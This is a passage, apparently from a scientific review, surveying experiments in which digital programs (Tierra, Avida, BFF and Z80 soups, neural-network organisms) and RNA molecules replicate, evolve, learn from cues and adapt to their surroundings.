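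Ray repeated the run, changing only the random numbers, and each population reached a minimum program length and never got below it, however long the run continued. One stopped at 22 instructions, others at 27 and 30. The longer programs could evidently have been shorter, but no small change led to a shorter version that worked. Raising the mutation rate sped up improvement only to a point. When mutations hit half or more of the individuals in each generation, populations became unstable and often died out.

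A much longer run, of 15 billion processor steps, produced a more elaborate program. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the start. The descendant's loop copies three instructions before it jumps back, so it spends less time checking and jumping. Programmers call this technique unrolling the loop.

The same descendant also evolved a way to get more processor time. It has 36 instructions but reserves 72 places in memory for each offspring. In that run, the system allocated processor time in proportion to the memory a program held, so reserving twice the space doubled its share. This is another functional sub-goal, and again a fixed trait, because the program reserves the extra space every time. It would gain nothing from doing so if every program got equal processor time.

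When longer programs carried no penalty, many became longer without becoming more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish analysed a run of six billion processor steps in which each program received processor time in proportion to its length. He estimated each program's complexity as the amount of information, measured in instructions, that it needed to interact with other programs as it did. Programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their estimated complexity did not rise. The ancestor scored about 70, and a later program of 397 instructions scored about 34. Most of the extra code evidently made no difference to behaviour. Standish notes that complexity might take longer to build up, but he also describes a general view that programs in Tierra quickly exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment.

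Interactions between programs delayed the stall in Tierra but did not prevent it. They produced several new ways to exploit neighbours, but Standish found no continuing rise in complexity.

### Can any replicator evolve?

Ray wrote the ancestor himself and designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutations, so his results might depend on those choices. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) took a less selective sample by searching for replicators among random programs in Avida. They generated a billion programs at each of three lengths and ran them to find those whose offspring could also reproduce.

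| Program length | Replicators among a billion random programs |
|---|---|
| 8 instructions | 6 |
| 15 instructions | 58 |
| 30 instructions | 106 |

Many of these 170 programs did not copy themselves exactly. The six shortest could, but those with 15 or 30 instructions made errors even when the experimenters switched off random mutation. These errors came from the programs' own instructions, which skipped or repeated parts of the code in the same way every time, and they supplied some of the variation that an exact copier lacks. LaBar and colleagues call such a program a proto-replicator because its flawed copies can eventually give rise to an exact copier.

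The team then let each replicator evolve in ten populations of 3,600 programs for 1,000 generations, where only faster copying could raise fitness. All but about 3% of the replicators more than doubled their fitness. The team classed the rest as evolutionarily sterile, though some of them may still have improved a little.

To look for abilities beyond faster copying, the team had to reward something else. Unlike Tierra programs, Avida programs do not interact directly, and *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* explains that experimenters add outside tasks to keep their evolution from stagnating. In this case, a program could read binary numbers from its surroundings and gain processor time by writing out the result of any of nine logical operations, such as NOT, which turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

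LaBar and colleagues tested the 58 replicators of length 15 under this regime, running ten populations of 10,000 programs for each one over 10,000 generations. All 58 gained at least one of the operations in at least one population, and most gained several. The standard hand-written Avida ancestor of the same length did worst, gaining new operations in only one population out of ten. So in Avida, the ability to evolve did not depend on a skilfully designed ancestor.

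These operations are new inherited traits, so they meet step 2. They do not meet step 3, a response to a cue. Their output depends on a number read from the environment, but a program that performs NOT does so whatever the number is, gets the same reward each time and does not change how it copies.

### When faster copying gets in the way

LaBar, Hintze and Adami's follow-up, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2016), tested whether becoming a better copier makes it harder to gain anything else. They examined a billion random programs of 15 instructions, and this time offspring had to be the same length. They found 75 replicators, of which 22 could copy themselves exactly.

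An Avida program has two position markers, a read-head for the instruction to copy and a write-head for the place to put it. Before copying can start, the heads must be 15 places apart. All but one of the replicators fell into two classes that do this differently, which LaBar and colleagues named after pairs of instructions in their code:

- The 62 hc replicators use the program's length, which the system supplies when it allocates memory, to move the write-head 15 places in one jump.
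- The 12 fg replicators run their copying loop about 15 times just to move both heads forward, then send the read-head back to the beginning and run the loop again to make the copy.

The remaining replicator was a hybrid. The preliminary loops make the fg method slower. If the copying loop contains L instructions, of which V are copy instructions, the number of steps needed for one offspring is roughly

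hc: 15 − L + 15 × L / V

fg: 15 × L + 15 − L + 15 × L / V

With a loop of four instructions, one of them a copy instruction, an hc replicator needs 71 steps and an fg replicator needs 131. Adding a second copy instruction to the loop (L = 5, V = 2) reduces the hc replicator's steps by a third, to about 48, but the fg replicator's by only 6%, to about 123. The fg loop is also harder to extend, because doing so takes at least two mutations. Selection for speed can therefore improve hc replicators much more. When LaBar and colleagues let all 75 replicators evolve for 1,000 generations with only speed rewarded, the fastest results all came from hc replicators.

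The fg replicators gained new abilities more often than the hc replicators. When logical operations were rewarded for 10,000 generations, 10 of the 12 fg replicators gained at least one operation in at least one of their ten populations, and 7 did so in all ten. Of the 62 hc replicators, 26 gained an operation in at least one population, and only one did so in all ten.

The team then took the fittest descendant of each replicator from the speed experiment and repeated the test. Only 7 of the 62 hc replicators now produced descendants with a new operation, down from 26. The fg results hardly changed.

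LaBar and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of free sites. Every mutation that speeds up an hc replicator commits another of its 15 sites to copying. A logical operation needs instructions of its own, and a mutation that puts one at an occupied site is likely to slow or break the copying. Selection removes the mutant before the rest of the operation can appear. The fg replicators gain fewer such improvements, so more of their sites remain free. Mutations at those sites do no harm and can accumulate until a few happen to form a useful operation.

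Selection favours each faster variant as it appears, and takes no account of the abilities that its descendants could have gained.

This result depends heavily on the programs' fixed length. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions and found 914 replicators, again of the same two classes. They let these programs grow as they evolved and found no trade-off between fast copying and new abilities. The fg replicators gained more fitness than the hc replicators and also grew longer, and only they gained new operations. C G and colleagues think the capacity to grow probably explains the difference from the earlier result. In the 2015 experiment, which also let length change, all 58 replicators gained an operation. The trade-off is therefore likely where space is scarce, but it is not a general law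 of self-replication.

### Free processor time

Such bare replicators can survive only because Avida gives every program some free processor time, which LaBar and colleagues describe as "base" energy. Programs can get more by performing logical operations, but a random replicator has no instructions for doing so.

They discuss what would happen if a program had to perform at least one operation, such as NOT, to get any energy. Replicators would be rarer, because a random program would need the right instructions to get energy as well as to copy itself. With 26 possible instructions, each additional site that needs a particular instruction makes a chance replicator 26 times as rare. Two such sites would reduce 75 replicators in a billion programs to about one in nine billion.

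An initial ability to obtain energy might also help later evolution, since a duplicated piece of the code could become the basis for another operation. A replicator that can only copy itself needs an outside supply of energy at the start. LaBar and colleagues argue that such a supply is not an unrealistic assumption for the first replicators on Earth, because some vents on the sea floor produce hydrogen and simple carbohydrates that a replicator might have used without genes for making its own.

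### Replicators from random interactions

Avida provides special instructions for allocating memory and dividing, and the random search tests each program separately. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) removed both forms of help. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs used BFF, a minimal language in which 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and most of the rest do nothing.

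In each round, or epoch, the system joins random pairs of programs end to end, runs each pair as a single program and then separates the halves. Because code and data share the same space, a running program can rewrite itself and its partner. The system never creates or removes programs, and it doesn't reward them for doing any task. But if a program happens to copy itself over its partner, the soup then contains two copies, and both can overwrite other programs in the same way.

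In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The team detected this by compressing the contents of the soup, which become much easier to compress when many programs are alike. They also ran several controls:

- After only 128 epochs, takeovers had occurred in just 3 runs out of 1,000, so replicators present at the start could explain few of them.
- When the team planted one hand-written replicator in the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. A single replicator is easily overwritten before it spreads.
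- With no random mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, takeovers occurred in about half of runs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other, rather than from lucky starting conditions or random mutation.

The choice of programming language strongly affected whether replicators appeared. In one version of Forth, a language that works by stacking up values, a single byte can copy itself to the partner program, and replicators took over nearly all runs within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one kind of instruction, no replicator appeared even after billions of executions. Hand-written replicators spread quickly in SUBLEQ when the team planted them, but the shortest the team could write was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but that did not arise by chance either.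 The team suspects that the length of the simplest replicator is a major factor, though not the only one.

### A simpler explanation

Some of the same researchers have since revised the account of how the first replicators appear. The 2024 experiments could detect replicators only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs. The detector runs a program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and repeats this for five generations. If enough of the code survives in several independent trials, the program counts as a replicator.

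They then compared the soup with methods in which programs never interact.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
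| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the length of a program, which makes it easier to line up the original with the place for the copy. The soup beats uniform sampling by a factor of about six, but sampling with a simple change to the mix of bytes beats the soup. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an especially powerful way to find replicators in BFF.

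One objection is that sampling whole new programs changes far more bytes than the soup does, so another test used gradual mutation, changing one byte in 200 per round. With the best mix of bytes, this took 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup. With all byte values equally likely, it took 950 million, so the result depends on choosing a good mix. A useful mix arises in the soup without anyone choosing it, but people can easily specify a better one.

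Interaction is still essential, because a program that cannot write to another cannot spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from building up longer pieces of copied code, replicators still appeared, somewhat later, but did not take over. The simpler explanation is that short replicators are common enough for a random search to find, and interaction then lets them multiply. This also fits the failure of SUBLEQ, where the shortest known replicators are long enough to be extremely rare.

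The soups offer much less evidence about how replicators adapt than about how they originate. In one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced in detail, the first replicator could not tolerate zeros in the code. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators took over. In another experiment, programs ran from random starting points on one long strip of memory. The replicators tended to have a long stretch of code with no function in front of a short copying routine. The team thinks this padding probably makes a run less likely to start in the middle of the routine and fail. Both cases look like step 2, although the team did not test either trait by removing it.

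No one has reported learning or a response to a cue in these BFF and Forth soups. On the long strip, replicators kept changing but stayed broadly similar, and in one very short replicator only one instruction varied, with no effect on what the replicator did. Copying routines can still improve in ways that free space for something else. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) found in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that compact copiers in soups of Z80 machine code replaced ones that filled the entire program, even when no task was rewarded. The change was faster when solving a task gave programs more chances to copy.

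## What did they evolve when their surroundings could feed, harm or inform them?

Experiments that rewarded only faster copying did not establish that any individual program responded to a cue, and most gave the programs little to respond to. Other researchers have built surroundings that can kill a program, supply it with energy or carry information about what to do next. Responses to cues evolved in several of these experiments, and so did simple forms of learning. But the researchers decided what would kill or feed the programs, so it is important to separate what the researchers supplied from what evolved.

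### Survival without a reward

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, asked whether reproduction under threat of death could produce intelligent behaviour without any reward. Their organisms live in a row of cells, which was 32 cells long in the first experiment. Each organism is a neural network that takes in readings from a simulated task and outputs actions, with 32 neurons in its hidden layer.

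At every time step, each organism has a fixed chance of replicating. The system picks one of the two neighbouring cells and, only if it is empty, places a copy there with randomly altered connection strengths. The system does all the copying, so the organisms contain no copying instructions. Organisms that live longer get more chances to replicate, and once the row is full, space appears only when one dies.

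In the first task, an organism pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and dies if the pole tips too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 time steps on average. Around the 225th organism, the average jumped to 1,500, and after about 300 organisms, one appeared that never dropped the pole. Its descendants soon filled the row and deaths stopped. Evolution must have stopped too, since there was no free cell for a new variant.

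Schmidgall and Hays then turned Atari games into matters of life and death, with some odd results:

- In Pong, an organism died if the ball got past its paddle, but gained nothing by scoring. The population evolved to hold the paddle in a spot to which the opponent always returned the ball, so the rally never ended.
- In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ends the game, which also ended the organism's life. The organisms evolved to shoot every alien except one and then dodge its fire.
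- In a boxing game, falling behind on points was fatal, but so was winning early, because the match ends at 100 points. Organisms that won quickly spread at first. Later ones scored only when necessary and let the clock run down.

Other organisms had to forage, and died when their energy ran out. A two-link robot arm gained energy whenever its tip reached a target, which then moved. The arm evolved to spin rapidly while folding and extending, sweeping over every possible target position. A simulated cheetah gained energy by moving forward, and evolved a gait competitive with one from a reward-based method.

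These networks respond to cues within a lifetime, which is the third of the four steps of adaptation. For example, the push on the cart depends on which way the pole is falling. But the first organism already had sensors connected to its motors, so evolution only had to tune the connections. Useful traits still had difficulty spreading in tasks that combined short lives with a lot of randomness. In a walking task with random variation in the actions, the population kept crashing until Schmidgall and Hays mutated only 10% of offspring and let copies land anywhere in the row.

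### Following gradients and trails

Avida experiments on sensing start with a program that can only copy itself. The language includes instructions for sensing and moving, but a program acquires them only by mutation.

*On the evolution of motility and intelligent tactic response* (2008) describes programs that evolved to follow a gradient, as some bacteria do. Following a gradient requires comparing the current reading with an earlier one. The behaviour evolved both when a ready-made instruction supplied the two readings and when it supplied only the current one, so that a program had to store the previous reading itself.

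Grabowski (2009), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation*, moved on to trails of food on a grid, where the programs needed progressively more memory:

- When every turn had its own cue for left or right, programs evolved a fixed response to each cue.
- When only the first turn showed the direction and later turns carried a cue for "same as last time", programs evolved to store the direction for life.
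- When the direction could change along the trail, programs evolved to update what they had stored.

The "same as last time" cue leads to a left turn after one experience and a right turn after another. This barely passes the test for step 4, learning from experience, because the cue always means the same thing.

### An unexpected step-counter

*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that evolved to count its steps. The researchers ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 programs, all descended from a 100-instruction program that could only replicate. Each program had its own trail, with either all right turns or all left turns. Programs received extra processing speed for following their trails. This bonus doubled with each new step on the trail, and each step off it cancelled one doubling.

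A program can sense only the cell it occupies, so the team expected even the best programs to step off the end of the trail once before stopping. But on right-turn trails, one program turned back at the end without stepping off.

It does this with a loop of 16 instructions. The program turns right, reads the cue and skips as many instructions as the number it read. "Straight on" reads as 0, so the program skips nothing and the next instruction turns it back to the left. "Right" reads as 2, so the program skips the left turn and keeps its right turn. It then takes a step, adds one to a counter and repeats the loop until the counter reaches 128, after 127 steps.

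The limit of 128 comes from the program position of the instruction that sets it. Both right-turn trails happened to have 127 steps after the third turn. A mutation in an ancestor of this program inserted one instruction before the loop, which moved the limit-setting instruction to position 128. That ancestor was the first in the lineage to manage both kinds of trail.

Grabowski and colleagues rewarded programs for staying on the trail, but not for counting. They traced the lineage of a program that evolved a counter and found that the lineage's first instruction for movement appeared within seven generations and nearly doubled fitness. But the sequence that reads a cue and skips ahead brought no immediate advantage, and three simultaneous mutations that formed part of the counter lowered fitness by about 3%. Selection for small improvements therefore cannot explain the whole history.

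The step-counter evolved in only one of the 50 populations, and it worked poorly on unfamiliar trails. On a longer right-turn trail, the program followed the path to the end but never left the loop, so it failed to replicate.

### Learning what a cue means

*The Evolutionary Origins of Cognition* (Pontes, 2021) describes experiments, first published by Pontes and four colleagues in 2020, in which the meaning of some cues was uncertain. The numbers for "straight on" and "off the trail" were fixed, but the system chose new random numbers for "left" and "right" each time a program was born. A program could not inherit what these numbers meant, so it had to learn by trial and error.

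The ancestor consisted of blank instructions and a single ready-made "reproduce" instruction. A program's score on the trail determined how fast its offspring ran, but the program could not read its score.

Most populations that mastered the trail evolved a strategy that Pontes calls error recovery. For example, a program turns right at every turn cue, and if that takes it off the trail, it steps back and turns left. It makes the same mistake at every left turn and scores about 80%. A learning program also makes the first mistake, but it stores the number it responded to wrongly and turns the correct way from then on. It scores 97% to 99%. Its learning is a clear case of step 4, because a number that had no meaning at birth comes to trigger the correct turn.

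Learning was rare, and it depended on how the trails began. In 150 populations, the first turn or two were predictable across generations. Programs could finish the trail in 54 of these populations, and in 11 of those they did it by learning. In another 50 populations, the first turns were unpredictable, and no program got past the first turn.

Learning would also have helped on the unpredictable trails. Pontes attributes the difference to the simpler abilities that learning is built from, such as moving, distinguishing cues and stepping back after an error. A predictable start favours these abilities before learning has evolved.

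Learning could appear suddenly once its parts had evolved. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the score from 81% to 98% by making the program store the current cue after recovering from an error. The code for storing cues had been there for many generations without affecting the score.

Pontes also ran 900 populations on trails where the two turn cues swapped meanings about 85% of the way along. Some ability to relearn evolved in 18 populations. In 10 of those, programs could relearn however many times the cues changed, although their ancestors had faced only one swap in a lifetime.

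Learning is probably rare partly because error recovery already works well. A learning program can also take longer to run, and mutations can break it more easily, so a faster program that makes more mistakes may leave more offspring.

Pontes found something similar in simulated cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis. The ancestral cells ran their genes for growth and photosynthesis at a low, constant rate. Most populations evolved a higher constant rate. Only some evolved to adjust gene activity to the daily light cycle, but these replicated faster than all the others.

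### Evolving copying and problem-solving together

Copying was built into all of these experiments. Cicala and colleagues instead started with random bytes, so copying had to evolve, along with anything else that was useful.

Researchers divided 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 separate grids, or niches. The programs used the machine code of the Z80, an early microprocessor. Each niche had its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n, n² or n³. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so calculating n² requires a loop of repeated additions.

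A program first runs alone in a test. The system puts a number from 0 to 15 in register D, one of the processor's small storage locations, and reads the program's answer from register E. If the program is right for three different numbers, its chance of interacting with a partner rises from 0.3 to as much as 1. As in the BFF soup, the two programs then run as one and have to do any copying themselves, so correct answers only give a program more chances to copy itself.

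Within a million rounds, programs had evolved that could both copy themselves and solve tasks. The early replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, and the pairs of instructions this required filled the whole program. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they had no room for a solution and overwrote programs that could solve tasks. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The shortest one the team tested needs only four bytes. The number of solved tasks rose once these replicators took over.

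Mutations are also less likely to break compact copiers, which helps explain why these outcompeted other copiers even without tasks. With LDIR and its closest relatives disabled, populations evolved a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. Without tasks, this loop had not fully replaced the early method after ten million rounds.

Programs needed contact between niches to solve the harder tasks. In 5% of pairings, the system drew the partner from the whole population, so code that solved a simple task could spread to a niche with a harder one. Without this mixing, programs solved only linear tasks such as 2n. In separate runs that each gave the whole population a single task, programs solved at most the 15 simplest tasks.

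To measure how much carrying a copying routine limited programs, Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the system copied programs perfectly, so they could use all 32 bytes for calculation.

| Type of task | Runs that solved it, with evolved copying | Runs that solved it, with built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, such as n² | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| Cubic, such as n³ | 4–7% | 21–31% |

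Built-in copying frees space and removes copying errors, and either could explain the difference. The result fits the shortage of free sites that LaBar and colleagues found in fixed-length Avida programs. It also supports Taylor's view that a good seed for evolution would leave most of the copying to its environment. Evolved copying led to the same solutions by more varied routes, but that did not make up for the disadvantage.

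### A program that copies only when it has a partner

The test also penalised long runs. For a program that passed, the chance of interacting was

p = 1 − C × k / 512

where k is the average number of instructions it ran, 512 is the most it could run, and C sets the size of the penalty, usually 0.3. A program that never stopped had a chance of 0.7, while one that stopped after 26 instructions had a chance of about 0.98. Programs consistently evolved to halt once they had the answer.

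In a minority of runs, programs halted early when tested but kept running when they had a partner. The difference depended on register D, which holds the input during a test and is therefore non-zero 15 times out of 16, but always holds zero during an interaction. To check for this behaviour, Cicala and colleagues ran the same program with D at a test value and with D at zero. This comparison, which is needed to establish step 3, confirmed that the same program behaved differently in the two cases. The behaviour became more common as the penalty increased, but the correlation was weak.

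Some other programs used register D to avoid wasting time on copying during the test, when the system discards the copy. One of these, which calculates n², contains the two bytes of the LDIR instruction, but they work as an instruction only if the processor starts reading in the right place. Whether the program copies itself also depends on the zero flag, a single bit that records whether the last calculation gave zero.

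| Bytes | Instruction | Under test, with D = n (not zero) | With a partner, D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Jump if the zero flag is off | The flag starts on, so there is no jump | Same |
| 2 | Load the program's own first byte into E | E becomes 32, the address where the partner's half begins | Same |
| 3–6 | Load BC from a memory address | The processor reads the two LDIR bytes as part of the address, so it copies nothing | Same |
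| 7 | Add D and the carry bit to A | A changes from 255 to n, and the flag goes off | A changes from 255 to 0, and the flag stays on |
| 8–9 | Jump to byte 4 if the flag is on | No jump | Jumps into the middle of the earlier instruction |
| 4 | Load C from E | Not reached | Sets how much to copy |
| 5–6 | LDIR | Not reached | Copies the program over its partner |

During a test, the program continues from byte 10, which sends it to byte 16. There it sets a counter to n and clears A. It passes another jump that does not trigger, then adds n to A n times, which gives n². It puts the result in E and halts. If the test input is zero, the test is indistinguishable from an interaction, so the program makes a useless copy before it outputs the result.

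Skipping the copy saves 32 to 46 steps. With C at 0.3, this raises the chance of interacting by about 0.02 to 0.03, or two or three extra interactions per hundred opportunities. The benefit is small, but the response requires very few extra bytes, because the same bytes serve as an address in one situation and as the copying instruction in the other.

### Replicators that earn their energy

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave Z80 programs an energy budget. They started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes, and each instruction used one unit of energy. In most of their experiments, each program automatically received 24 units per round, enough for an efficient replicator of about 11 bytes to copy itself and save some energy. Programs ran simultaneously in pairs, and the one with more energy ran faster.

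The language also had a STEAL instruction, which takes energy from the partner but destroys a fifth of it. Stealing gives an immediate advantage, but the populations evolved to do it very little, even with random partners and no memory of earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues think thieves waste the energy they need for copying, while other programs build up reserves, run faster and can overwrite a thief before it finishes.

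Jha and colleagues attribute the decline of theft to the combination of wasteful stealing and copying methods that can themselves evolve. Waste alone does not explain the decline, since thieves made up roughly a fifth of the population throughout when the team varied the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25% to 95%. In a simplified model, thieves took over if the energy gained in each encounter determined who replicated next, but died out if energy saved earlier determined it.

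In the final experiments, programs had to earn most of their energy. Free energy arrived only when a program's reserves fell below a threshold, such as 25% of capacity. To earn more, a program could add its own input to a number fixed by its location (the solo task) or add its input to its partner's (the joint task). In units of the basic ration, the rewards were:

- 5 each if both programs solved the solo task;
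- 6 each if both solved the joint task;
- 2 for a program that solved the joint task first and 7 for its partner, if the partner then solved the solo task.

The solo task is safer, but programs came to favour the joint task, and theft stayed rare. They solved more joint tasks when they interacted only with neighbours. As free energy became more plentiful, they solved fewer tasks of either kind.

Earning energy is a functional sub-goal here. But a program counts as "cooperative" in this study as long as it does not use STEAL, even though it still reproduces by overwriting its partner. Avoiding theft is also a fixed trait if the program treats every partner alike. Adding two inputs, whatever they are, resembles the logical operations in Avida, so these results establish step 2 but not step 3.

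### Did the experimenters supply the goals?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that whoever decides what kills or feeds a program has already given it a goal. If moving forward provides energy, it is not surprising that running evolves.

Schmidgall and Hays's work is especially open to this objection. Their organisms have a fixed chance of replicating at each time step, so selection favours long life. A designer who awarded one point for each time step survived would rank the organisms in much the same order. When Schmidgall and Hays wanted different behaviour, they changed the food rule, which served the same purpose as changing a reward. After the endless Pong rally, they made organisms score regularly to stay alive, and the next population evolved a paddle position from which it scored without ever conceding. After the robot arm's spinning trick, they made movement use energy,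 and slow, precise reaching evolved.

Systems that optimise an explicit score also find loopholes their designers did not expect, so it is not enough to reply that the results were surprising.

The researchers set the payoffs, but the organisms evolved their own ways of getting them. Schmidgall and Hays made the end of a Space Invaders game fatal, but they did not program the organisms to spare the last alien. Grabowski and colleagues rewarded steps along a trail, and counting evolved as one way to earn the reward. Pontes's programs could not read their scores, so they had to evolve their own way of treating some readings as bad, which Pontes calls an intrinsic value system. In the programs that learned, this system also provided the feedback for learning, because reading an empty cell made a program both step back and store the cue.

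The objection applies least to the programs that used register D. Cicala and colleagues put a number in D so that programs could calculate with it, and no rule rewarded a program for distinguishing a test from an interaction. The number differed between the two as a side effect of the set-up, and programs evolved to use that difference as a cue. Even so, the researchers had chosen to penalise long runs.

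| Study | Copying | What fed, killed or helped | Sensing | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and Hays | The system did it | A death or food rule for each task | Built in and connected to a network | Balancing, dodging, reaching and running |
| Grabowski and colleagues | The ancestor had a copying routine | Faster processing for following a trail | A ready-made instruction, acquired by mutation | Trail-following and, once, step-counting |
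| Pontes (trails) | A single ready-made instruction | Faster offspring for following a trail, and death at an age limit | A ready-made instruction, acquired by mutation | Error recovery and, rarely, learning |
| Cicala and colleagues | Evolved from random bytes | More interactions for correct answers, fewer for long runs | Test input in a register | Compact copying, calculation and sometimes a response to register D |
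| Jha and colleagues | Evolved from random bytes | Energy costs, theft and paid tasks | Access to the program's own input and its partner's | Copying, little theft and joint calculation |

Natural surroundings also feed and kill. Bacteria in a pond die if they run out of food, but nobody chose that rule to make them swim. The experimenters chose tasks that they hoped programs could solve, and provided readings that helped solve them. Their results show that selection can connect a useful cue to a beneficial behaviour. They do not show how often surroundings that nobody designed would provide both a useful cue and a benefit from acting on it. The objection therefore refutes the claim that replication alone produces intelligent behaviour, but not the claim that blind replicators can evolve sub-goals that nobody specified.

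These experiments provide the least evidence about how sensors originate. In Avida, a single mutation can give a program the complete ability to read a grid cell, whereas a living cell has to build its sensors from molecules. When Pontes removed the instruction for stepping back, many programs evolved an equivalent movement using other instructions. None of these experiments removed the sensing instruction to test whether programs could evolve a replacement for it too.

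## How do self-copying molecules respond to their surroundings?

How a self-copying molecule reacts to its surroundings depends on its shape and on what it binds to. It has no ready-made sensing instruction, unlike an Avida program, which can gain a working sensor from a single mutation. Experimenters still give these molecules a lot of help, mainly by supplying most of the copying machinery.

### Viral RNA in a test tube

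Qβ is a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. It carries its genes on a strand of RNA, a chain of four kinds of building block called nucleotides. An enzyme called a replicase copies the strand. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, mixed this RNA with purified replicase and nucleotides in a test tube without bacteria. They wanted to know what would happen to the RNA if all it had to do was multiply as fast as possible.

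The team made 74 transfers, each time moving a small sample of the reaction into a fresh mixture of replicase and nucleotides. Each transfer diluted the RNA about 12-fold, so any type that multiplied less than that between transfers became rarer. The team shortened the reactions in stages, from 20 minutes to 5, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

By the last transfer, the RNA was only 17% of its original length and the replicase was assembling RNA 2.6 times as fast as at the start, so new copies appeared about 15 times as fast (2.6 ÷ 0.17).

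After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. Inside a bacterium, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the replicase. In the tube, Mills and colleagues supplied the replicase and moved the RNA themselves, so these genes only slowed copying. A molecule that had lost some of these genes was copied faster and made up more of the next sample. But the RNA could not shrink indefinitely, because the replicase copies only RNA with certain recognition sequences. The replicase could not fully copy random fragments of the viral RNA.

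This is the first of the four steps of adaptation, copying faster, and it resembles the shrinking of Ray's programs from 80 instructions to 22. However, Ray's ancestor program could only copy itself, whereas the viral RNA started with other abilities (von Neumann's component D) and lost them through selection.

### Adapting to shortages and poisons

Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, made the surroundings harsher. In some series of transfers, they supplied very little CTP or ATP, two of the four nucleotides used to build RNA. In another series, they added tubercidin, a drug that resembles part of ATP. The replicase sometimes builds the drug into the RNA, and it slows copying. Each series produced a variant that copied faster than an unadapted one under the same conditions.

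| Conditions | Doubling time, unadapted variant | Doubling time, adapted variant |
|---|---|---|
| CTP at 1% of the normal level | 1.81 minutes | 1.41 minutes |
| ATP at 1.5% of the normal level | 8.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Low ATP with tubercidin | 4.1 minutes | 2.0 minutes |

The gains in the first and last rows were specific to the conditions. With plenty of every nucleotide, both variants in the first row doubled in 0.42 minutes. Both variants in the last row doubled in 1.0 minute without tubercidin.

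The variants selected on scarce CTP did not become measurably shorter or use measurably less CTP, although either change would be an obvious way to cope with the shortage. They also copied faster than the unadapted variant when any of the other three nucleotides was scarce. Levisohn and Spiegelman suggested that mutations had changed how the RNA folds and that the new shape helped the replicase work with low supplies of nucleotides, but they had not yet tested this. The tubercidin-resistant RNA took up the drug about as often as its predecessor, so its resistance did not come from keeping the drug out.

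These adaptations reach step 2, a new fixed trait. The resistant RNA has the same sequence whether or not the drug is present, but the sequence is an advantage only when the drug is there. RNA has also adapted to ethidium bromide, a dye that hinders copying. After 25 transfers, it was more resistant to the dye and had three single-nucleotide changes, according to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*.

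Sumper and Luce (1975), in *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures*, found self-copying RNA that came closer to responding to its surroundings. They left replicase and nucleotides together without adding any RNA, and self-copying RNA appeared after a delay. They argued that the replicase had made it from scratch, because further purification and several other tests counted against contamination. When they added a substance that normally stops copying, the RNA that appeared could copy itself anyway. Some of the RNA that arose with the dye acridine orange was what they called "addicted to the drug", meaning that it copied itself only when the dye was present.

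Identical molecules therefore behaved differently with and without the dye, which meets half of the test for step 3, a response to a cue. The difference must also benefit the molecule, but the RNA gained nothing by failing to copy when the dye was absent, so its response was not adaptive.

### RNA that encodes its own replicase

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan built a system in which RNA relies on its replicase gene for copying. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020), Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues started with an RNA of about 2,040 nucleotides that encodes the main part of the Qβ replicase. They added the molecules that *E. coli* uses to make proteins. These molecules use the RNA to make replicase, which then copies the RNA.

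The team enclosed the mixture in about two billion droplets of water in oil, each about two thousandths of a millimetre wide. In each round, they kept the droplets at 37°C for five hours, then replaced 80% of them with fresh droplets that contained no RNA. Finally, they stirred hard, so that droplets merged and split.

Parasites appeared within two rounds. They were about 220 nucleotides long and had lost the whole replicase gene, but kept the ends that the replicase recognises. Like the parasites in Tierra, they could multiply only by using the copying machinery of intact hosts, and the host and parasite populations rose and fell in cycles.

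The hosts then evolved resistance, partly through mutations that made their replicase worse at copying parasites. In direct competition, the original host less than doubled while an early parasite multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold alongside the same parasite, which hardly multiplied. New parasites of about 1,000 and 500 nucleotides also appeared. Furubayashi and colleagues interpret these changes as an evolutionary arms race.

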